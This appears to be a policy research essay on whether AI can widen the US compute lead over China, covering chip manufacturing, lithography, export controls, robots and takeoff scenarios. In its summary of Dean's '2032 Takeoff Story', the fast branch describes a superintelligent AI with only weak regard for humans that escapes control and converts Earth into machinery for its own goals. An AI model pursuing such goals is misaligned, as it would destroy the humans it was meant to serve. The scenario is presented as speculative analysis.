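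Large AI dies are much harder to stack than small phone dies. Epoch AI considers a phone die of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die would be:

0.7^(800/137) ≈ 12%

A stack works only if both of its dies work, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1 or 2% of the AI stacks would. Testing the dies before joining them would avoid much of this loss. Huawei could also use smaller dies, as it already does in the Ascend 950. It doesn't plan to sell a folded AI chip until 2030. LogicFolding can make each chip faster and more efficient, but it doesn't give SMIC more transistors per wafer, because a folded chip needs two layers of silicon.

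SMIC's limited capacity affects the whole Chinese industry. Fifteen chip designers are competing for its 7-nanometre-class production, which *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes as a more immediate constraint than design ability. China aims to increase its output of advanced chips fivefold, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But a full year of revenue at that rate would equal only about a fifth of TSMC's planned investment for 2026, so SMIC needs a lot of outside money to expand at a similar scale.

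### Lithography machines

SMIC needs more lithography machines to make many more advanced wafers, and nearly all the machines it relies on came from abroad. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

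China has begun to build its own immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* calls this mass production, but reports that the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's output of 130. If all 25 planned machines worked well, they would add about 7% to the 340 that China already has.

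Chinese toolmakers have done better with other equipment, especially machines for etching and for depositing thin layers. They now supply over a quarter of the chipmaking tools sold in China, up from less than a tenth in 2021. They can also test new machines on a working production line at JHICC, a former memory maker, which gives them experience they couldn't get in a laboratory.

China's EUV machine is still a prototype. Engineers completed it in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by TrendForce. It could produce EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Asia Times reports that it takes up nearly an entire factory floor, and that Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate prototype,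 which is only a light source. Its performance is far below what a chip factory needs, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

Chinese engineers don't have to spend years finding out whether EUV lithography is practical, because ASML has already shown that it works, using a laser and drops of tin to produce the light. They can also take old machines apart, and China's EUV project has hired former ASML engineers. When the project can't buy parts openly, it uses middlemen to hide where the parts are going, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

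But China can't mass-produce a machine from salvaged parts, so it would need its own suppliers for thousands of precise components. The mirrors are among the hardest to make. If one of Zeiss's round mirrors were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't match this smoothness yet. Engineers can measure a mirror from an old machine to see how smooth it has to be, but they still have to learn how to polish and coat new ones. Secrecy may also slow them down, because the project's teams work in isolation and don't know what the others are doing.

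Forecasts for Chinese EUV differ by about eight years, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Who gives the date | What should be ready | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, through Reuters' sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources themselves | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial EUV light source | 2029–2031 |
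| Epoch AI | Chinese advanced lithography machines | probably after 2030 |
| Experts cited by Jo | A commercially viable EUV machine | not before about 2036 |

The earlier dates deserve skepticism. CSIS reported that Huawei was aiming for 5-nanometre EUV production by 2026 and volume production by 2027, and the official target is now at least a year later. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Ahn says China also announced a DUV machine a few years ago, and he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

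ASML needed most of a decade to get from working EUV machines to mass production. If China took eight years from its prototype, it would reach mass production in about 2033, or in 2029 if copying halved that time. The early 2030s therefore seem more likely than 2028 or 2036, though AI could bring the date forward by helping engineers design optics and find faults.

China's first production EUV machine would have little effect on the compute lead. Patel estimates that producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.4 EUV machines, so 20 Chinese machines as good as ASML's would support only about six gigawatts. The rest of the world's EUV machines could support more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

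### Automated chip design in China

Chinese engineers can also use AI to design chips, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Some of the earliest work on fully automatic processor design is Chinese, including the program that derived a simple processor from examples of inputs and outputs. Researchers have continued this work in the QiMeng project, which aims to automate the design of processors and the basic software that runs on them. A simple processor is far simpler than a large AI chip, so these projects don't show that China has an advantage over OpenAI or Nvidia.

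Design agents also need good EDA software because they rely on its feedback to correct their mistakes. That feedback would get worse if Chinese engineers lost access to American EDA tools. Huawei is trying to replace those tools, but according to CSIS it needs its own layout algorithms, simulations and models of manufacturing processes, which draw on decades of industrial experience. AI could write much of the software, but accurate process models also require measurements from real wafers. SMIC can provide these for its own processes but not for TSMC's.

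Better designs are valuable to China because wafers are scarce there. But if AI shrank chips equally in both countries, China's compute would grow while the ratio of American to Chinese compute hardly changed. To catch up through design alone, Chinese companies would have to improve their chips faster than American companies do, despite having weaker AI and less access to advanced manufacturing.

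### Robots, electricity and materials

China is much stronger in the industries that matter for the chip production loop, in which AI and robots build and run more factories. Over the past five years, Chinese factories have installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Chinese manufacturers supplied over 57% of the domestic robot market in 2024, surpassing foreign companies for the first time. China also made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 90% of the world total.

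China's electric vehicle makers can reuse batteries, cameras and sensors in robots. According to MERICS, China has 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid robot parts. This keeps prices low and would make it easier to increase production if robots became good enough to replace many workers.

China can also build factories quickly. The fastest new robot factories there take less than a year to build. In the 2010s, chip fabs took about a quarter less time to build in China than in the United States, though foreign companies owned many of the advanced fabs in China.

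*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes electricity as a core constraint on new data centres outside China. Electricity also takes the longest to double in Binder's model of an automated economy. A country that can expand its grid quickly would therefore have an advantage in the early years of an industrial explosion. It could also tolerate less efficient chips. RAND estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips, which would use more power. But the extra electricity is useful only if China has the chips.

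Rhodium Group also finds that China could severely disrupt robot production in other countries, because it controls much of the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries. If the United States needed robots to build fabs, China could slow the American chip production loop by withholding these parts. This would affect the chip technology loop less, since better designs for existing fabs don't require more robots.

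MERICS finds that China's humanoid robot industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software. Leading Chinese companies use Nvidia's Jetson modules to control their robots and its simulation software to train them. American export controls have not focused on such modules, but they could. China makes two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, and some robots could run on these or on SMIC's newer chips. Replacing Nvidia's software and its most powerful robot chips would take longer, though probably less time than developing EUV.

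China also imports precision parts. Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan supply 90% of the ball screws that robots use for exact movements. Chinese humanoids have trouble with cables and small parts, which are common in chipmaking machines. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

Cost is another obstacle. MERICS cites a calculation that a humanoid robot would be commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, or two years of labour at 80,000 yuan a year. Humanoids now cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. A robot that is half as efficient as a person would have to work twice as many hours to justify even the lower price. Better AI could solve much of this problem by making the same robots more capable, and China would then have the factories to produce them cheaply.

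In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) doubt that production capacity is enough. They argue that an industrial revolution also needs strong demand, so that companies can sell what they make and invest in the next innovation. High wages in the United States encourage companies to automate. China has weak demand, too much capacity, high unemployment and persistent deflation, and its government has borrowed heavily to pay for AI and chips. Guo and Xu blame these problems on the Communist Party's control over credit, companies and household income, which they don't expect AI to fix.

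This is a serious objection to a robot boom led by private companies, because a factory owner won't buy robots to make goods that nobody wants. It is less convincing if the state pays for the expansion. In Binder's calculation, an automated economy running at today's operating hours doubles in 3 years with consumption and 1.5 years without it. A government could therefore speed up growth by holding down consumption and investing the difference, if it invested in useful factories and not in more unsold goods. China's record number of robot installations also suggests that its companies have found reasons to automate despite lower wages. Weak demand is clearly not the problem in chips, because Chinese designers want more wafers than SMIC can make.

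### Equipment controls and their gaps

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and extended its restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023. American controls also cover advanced machines for etching, deposition and measurement. The United States has not substantively updated its equipment rules since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. They leave several gaps:

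- **Older DUV machines.** China can still buy many of these, and its engineers can use multiple exposures to make more advanced chips with them.
- **Maintenance.** American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can.
- **Related companies.** Rules that name individual companies or sites may miss others connected to them. RAND reports that restricted Chinese companies even built bridges to neighbouring facilities that were not on the list.
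- **Stacking equipment.** China can still import most of the machines for joining dies, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding. Epoch AI notes that the Dutch toolmaker Besi, a leading supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in late 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would close some of these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict equipment for five Chinese companies and their affiliates, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If allies didn't adopt similar rules within several months, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines.

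Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Negotiators had softened the maintenance rules so that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than face a complete ban.

Supporters of the bill see DUV machines as the part of China's AI supply chain that is easiest to control. Hindustan Times argues that the bill would do little to slow China and would hurt Western companies. ASML made 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, and other toolmakers depend on Chinese customers even more. These sales help pay for the research that keeps the toolmakers ahead. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and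 learn from their data. China could also respond by restricting exports of raw materials.

Both sides may be right, but about different periods. China can replace only a few lithography machines a year, so a ban on new machines and strict limits on maintenance would probably reduce its chip output within a few years. Over a longer period, the same ban would guarantee Chinese toolmakers a large market and give them old machines to study. So the controls are most useful to the leader if it needs to hold its lead for only a few years.

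### Whether the rest of the industrial base can make up for chips

Forethought expects industry to matter more as automation moves from software to factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage at that stage, and whether they could lose the race to advanced AI but still come to dominate industry. Rhodium Group thinks China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain by itself; the United States would need its allies.

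This is a good argument about physical production as a whole. China could fall further behind in compute and still build more robots, power plants and weapons than the United States. But it is a weaker argument about the compute lead, because China can't turn a surplus of steel or robots into AI chips without lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Its industrial strength helps most where China can use it as leverage, for example to trade magnets for chips or looser export rules.

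A large industrial base could also help China overcome its limits in chipmaking. With enough AI researchers, robots and workshops, it could test many ways of making EUV mirrors at the same time and expand production quickly once one worked. If China made its first 20 production-ready EUV machines in 2033 and doubled its output every year, in 2036 it would pass ASML's planned output for 2028, about 110 machines a year. China would still have far fewer machines in total by then, but the size of its industry would begin to matter for advanced chips as well.

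## Whether faster hardware would arrive in time to matter

If AI began to speed up the production of lithography machines, the first extra machines would start making chips about three years later. China may not have large numbers of its own advanced machines until about 2036. Both developments could come too late to matter, because AI can also improve through better software on existing chips, and the main delay there is the few months needed to train a new model. New chips won't change the result if software puts the leader's AI far ahead within months. They will matter if progress takes many years, but the trailing country will also have that time to build.

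A growing hardware lead is therefore most useful if AI progress is neither very fast nor very slow, and forecasts cover the whole range. 80,000 Hours describes two camps of forecasters. One expects better algorithms to cause an intelligence explosion within 3 to 12 months. The other thinks algorithms aren't enough on their own and expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

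GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, is an example of the slow view. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, and owners reinvest their revenue in computer hardware. Under its default assumptions, GDP doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. Both countries could build several generations of fabs in that time.

80,000 Hours considers a mixture of the two quite likely. AI progress might slow after 2028, as compute becomes harder to scale up, and then a breakthrough in the 2030s might start a fast software loop. Hardware would then matter even though the loop was short, because each country would enter it with the chips it had built over the previous decade. So the importance of faster hardware depends on how much a country can add before the software loop takes off.

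AI could have little time to help with hardware. If AI automates software research first, as Forethought expects, AI that can greatly speed up chipmaking may arrive only after the software loop has started. The hardware loops would then have time to work only if the software loop was weak or soon ran out of improvements.

### Forethought's gradual, bumpy and rapid cases

Forethought describes three cases that differ mainly in how much progress software improvements can produce alone. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

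In the gradual case, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress. AI needs more fabs and robots to improve faster, so delays in building them hold progress back at first. In the bumpy case, software improvements quickly raise effective compute about a thousandfold, then slow down. Growth through chips, fabs and robots follows, slowly at first. In the rapid case, software improvements alone raise effective compute at least a millionfold within months. AI then becomes good enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking, so hardware growth is fast from the start.

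At the recent pace, a thousandfold increase would take three years and a millionfold increase six. Forethought finds all three cases fairly plausible. It estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop accelerates by itself and about a 90% chance that all three loops together eventually do, setting aside regulation and conflict.

The bumpy case is the least favourable to a growing hardware lead, because the leader's rapid software progress would end just as the slow work on fabs began. As Davidson argued, the laggard would then have time to catch up in AI.

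The rapid case favours the leader more, but it depends on AI removing physical delays almost at once. Even if AI cut the three-year wait for extra lithography machines to one year, the machines would still arrive after a software explosion that lasted only months. They could help the leader use or defend an advantage that the software had already created.

### AI 2027 and its compute forecast

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, has superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) arriving at the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) calculated how much compute this would require and where it would come from. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all of this growth would come from ordinary progress. Each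 year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as much chip area.

AI-automated chip design adds little computing power in the forecast. Dean expected it to raise the average efficiency of chips made in 2027 to 2.4 times that of an H100, instead of 2.2 times. This 9% gain applies to chips that make up about 60% of the stock by December, so it adds only about 5% to the world's compute. Over the same year, AI's speedup of AI research grows from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. Dean considers his figures for chip production fairly well informed, but the research speedups depend on the scenario being right.

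In the scenario, hardware invented in mid and late 2027 comes into wide use only in 2028, after superintelligence arrives. The robot economy also comes in 2028, when AI directs the building of robots and factories in both the United States and China. New hardware therefore has little influence on who is ahead at the end of 2027, the decisive year, but it shapes what happens afterward.

The leading company gets more compute mainly in other ways. Its supply grows 40-fold in three years, tenfold because the world has more chips and fourfold because the company uses a larger share of them. China's share of world compute stays at about 13%, but the government gathers most of it into one national project, whose share of the world total rises from 2% to 12%. The leading American company holds 15 to 20% of world compute, or 1.3 to 1.7 times as much as the Chinese project, although the United States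 as a whole has several times as much as China. A government can redirect existing chips within months, much faster than anyone can build a fab.

So far, the supply of compute has matched or exceeded Dean's forecast. He expected the world to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while Epoch AI now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. He also expected the leading company to be using about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

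Dean was wrong to think a shortage of logic wafers was very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028, since wafers were already scarce by May 2026. He expected limits on wafers to slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If growth slows that much, an AI that got more computation from each wafer would be more valuable than he assumed, though the chips it designed wouldn't arrive any sooner.

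Some readers criticised the forecast for leaving Chinese factories out of its section on chip production. A defender replied that Dean's national shares already included Chinese-made, imported and smuggled chips. The defender added that Huawei's best system at the time was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much as Chinese companies. This reply is convincing for 2027, since Epoch AI now finds about 10% of the world's AI compute in China, slightly less than Dean assumed. The criticism matters more if AI takes longer, because even the defender thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, through its own EUV machines and more plentiful electricity.

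### Dean's 2032 story

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (Romeo Dean, November 2025) is a scenario with later dates, in which China's factories have time to matter. It follows one history up to the start of 2033 and then splits into two.

In the shared part, China triples its chip subsidies to $120 billion a year in late 2026. It mass-produces DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips in 2027 and EUV machines in early 2031. By then it makes a larger number of advanced wafers than the West, but they provide only half as much computing power because most use older processes. Robots spread even faster. In 2032 China has 200 million, at about $2,000 each, and is making 100 million more a year. The United States has spent the same amount on robots but has only 40 million, because its robots cost five times as much.

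In January 2033, AI takes over all coding at the leading AI companies, which are American. What happens next depends on the kind of algorithm that AI research finds.

In the fast branch, the leading American company has about 400 million H100-equivalents. It had used only 20 million for its own research, and now assigns 100 million to its new AI. A month later, AI can do all of the company's research. By April it has invented "brain-like" algorithms that learn from a thousandth of the data. Chinese spies can pass on the code, but China can't quickly repeat the six-month training run behind the company's AI or steal the finished model. The company spends two months trying to make the next system love humans, then trains it over the summer. By the end, the system is superintelligent and the United States has won the race.

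The American victory doesn't last, because the AI's affection for people is only a small part of what it wants. The AI invents wonderful technology, becomes bored and spreads through the galaxy, turning matter, and eventually Earth, into machinery for its own satisfaction.

In the slow branch, the breakthrough is AI that learns continuously from its work. Progress then depends on the data the AI gathers in use and its judgement about which research to pursue, both of which take time to develop. Chinese spies soon hear of the method, and within months several companies in both countries have invented it independently. The two governments agree to limit military AI, but both secretly break the agreement.

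By early 2034 China leads in AI chip production. Robots have helped it build and run fabs, and its output has grown eightfold since 2031, compared with fourfold for the Western supply chain. A chip equivalent to an H100 costs a Chinese AI company $500 and an American one $2,500. The United States fears defeat and begins to sabotage Chinese AI companies. China retaliates and blockades Taiwan, which cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by 40%.

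China fully automates AI research in late 2034 and has superintelligence by June 2035, with the United States four months behind. American drones and robots attack Chinese data centres but fail to stop the training. The Chinese AI then takes charge of nearly a billion robots and doubles the country's robots and computing power every month. It also builds air defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders. China keeps control of its AI, expands into space and gives other countries a small share of the galaxies.

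Dean thinks a fast takeoff favours the United States, because it starts with more compute, but makes AI harder to control because everything happens so quickly. He thinks a slow takeoff gives China time to use its robots and catch up in compute, and gives everyone more time to work out how to control AI. He doesn't think China is inherently more likely to keep control of its AI.

He wrote the story on three Sundays and calls it poorly researched, especially in areas he doesn't know well. After talking to experts, he decided Chinese lithography would probably take longer than in the story. He lowered the chance he gives the story's dates, or earlier ones, from 50% to about 30%. He also widened his estimate of China's lead in robots from 5 times to between 4 and 10 times.

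Later lithography dates are a serious problem for the slow branch. If EUV production began in 2033 instead of 2031 and the later steps moved back with it, China would catch up in chip output in about 2036, after superintelligence arrives in the story. The story therefore depends on fast lithography progress in China and slow progress in AI.

The production figures are also too favourable to China. If China makes half as much computing power as the West in 2031 and its output then grows eightfold while the West's grows fourfold, the two are only level in early 2034. China's total stock would still be smaller. At the story's growth rates, its output from 2031 through 2033 adds up to about two-thirds of the West's, and the West also made more chips before 2031.

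China is unlikely to reach even half of Western output by 2031, since Nvidia alone would be at least 20 times ahead of Huawei in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory. China also has less money for a chip race unless the state provides it. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A small Chinese recovery is more plausible. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, assumes that the United States has 87% of AI compute in 2026 and China 11%, according to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future with AI. By the end of the decade, it assumes that the United States has 84% and China nearly 16%, which would reduce the American lead from about 8:1 to 5:1. The AI Futures Project expects very fast AI progress but doesn't expect it to widen the lead in compute before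 2030.

A new chip design takes one to two years, a fab at least two, and extra lithography machines about three. The next table compares these hardware delays with the length of the decisive period in each scenario.

| Scenario | From automated coding to superintelligence | New hardware that could arrive in that time |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | less than a year | a few specialised chips |
| 2032 story, fast branch | about 8 months | almost none |
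| 2032 story, slow branch | about 2.5 years | new chip designs and the first new fabs |
| Slow camp in 80,000 Hours | 5 to 20 years for the whole acceleration | new designs, fabs and lithography machines, in both countries |

### Whether a temporary lead could last

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case that a short lead could be enough in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He published it in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He was certain that American companies would have those chips, but considered it an open question whether China would.

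If China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Amodei said it was unclear whether this would last, but he saw a possibility that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If China did get the chips, both countries would have powerful AI. He thought China might then take the lead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses, helped by its large industrial base.

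His argument depends on AI improving AI, which is mostly the software loop. If that loop keeps going, the leader might stay ahead without any new fabs. If it slows after a burst, as in Forethought's bumpy case, the lead lasts only if the leader can turn it into an advantage that is harder to copy before the country behind it catches up. Better chips could be that advantage, but China is currently only a few months behind in AI, and better chips take longer than that to produce.

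The present situation is also somewhere between the two worlds Amodei described. By the estimates based on smuggling, China has roughly two million H100-equivalents, the scale he hoped export controls would prevent. But those chips are spread across many companies, and the United States has many more chips than it had when he wrote.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, restates the argument with more emphasis on compute. Anthropic expects compute to bring better algorithms and then a durable lead in AI. It also expects advanced AI to shorten research in semiconductors and other fields, so that a lead in AI widens the lead there too. Anthropic accepts that Chinese AI companies are not far behind, but thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the answers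 of American models. Anthropic would benefit from such restrictions because it competes with those companies.

A lead of 12 to 24 months would give the leader time to get one generation of AI-designed chips into large-scale production, but a fab begun with the new AI's help would not add much compute in that time. The lead could still last if governments kept the controls in place or if the software loop was strong, but new factories would arrive too late to be the initial reason it lasted.

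### How strong the software loop is now

AI companies' own figures suggest that AI has greatly changed their engineers' work. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article about recursive self-improvement (RSI), reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Code output per person has risen eightfold. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the post that made these figures famous, still treats AI that can fully build its own successor as a future possibility.

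An eightfold increase in code produces a smaller increase in research, because the rest of a researcher's work is as slow as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects surveys of productivity gains, which range from 1.4- to 2-fold among technical workers to roughly fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. These figures are self-reported and the survey questions differ, but the estimates have been rising.

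AI contributed less in a direct test by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. According to The Decoder, METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each trying to beat the record from March 2026, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The program was already highly optimised, so improving it was harder than much ordinary research.

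Cunningham and colleagues offer the most useful estimate of whether the software loop can accelerate by itself. They hold the supply of chips and human researchers fixed and ask whether better AI would still make progress faster and faster. It would if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

strength of the loop = return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI

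They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient raise the score by about 6.5 points, so the third number is 6.5. The loop accelerates if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15. From reported gains among AI engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop's strength is about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6.

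By this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but progress would still slow down if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing. But AI's effect on research has been increasing, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. If research effort still tripled, the first number would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Another estimate they cite, 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

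METR (2026) published a note by two of the paper's authors, who call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They describe several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, such as a lack of data or of compute for experiments, but they find none of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be too narrow to help chipmakers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at making AI training more efficient without improving as much at other work. The software loop would then speed up while fabs and lithography machines still took as long to build.

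An accelerating software loop would not necessarily favour one country either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which organisations that share improvements can accelerate together even when none of them could do so alone. If AI research works like this, a leader that kept its discoveries secret might slow itself down as well as its rivals. In the model, once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle also limits how quickly gains build up.

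The evidence from 2026 therefore fits the gradual or bumpy case slightly better than the rapid one, although a plausible change in one number would reverse this. If the software loop takes off before about 2029, the chips will come almost entirely from fabs that already exist or are under construction, and AI will have had little influence on how many there are. If it takes off after the mid-2030s, China may by then have its own EUV machines in large numbers. AI-designed chips and faster production could therefore add to the American lead in time to matter mainly if the takeoff comes between roughly 2029 and 2035. Dean's story and the mixed scenario from 80,000 Hours both put it in or near those years, but in Dean's fast branch a company could then gain more in a month by redirecting its existing chips than from any new fab.
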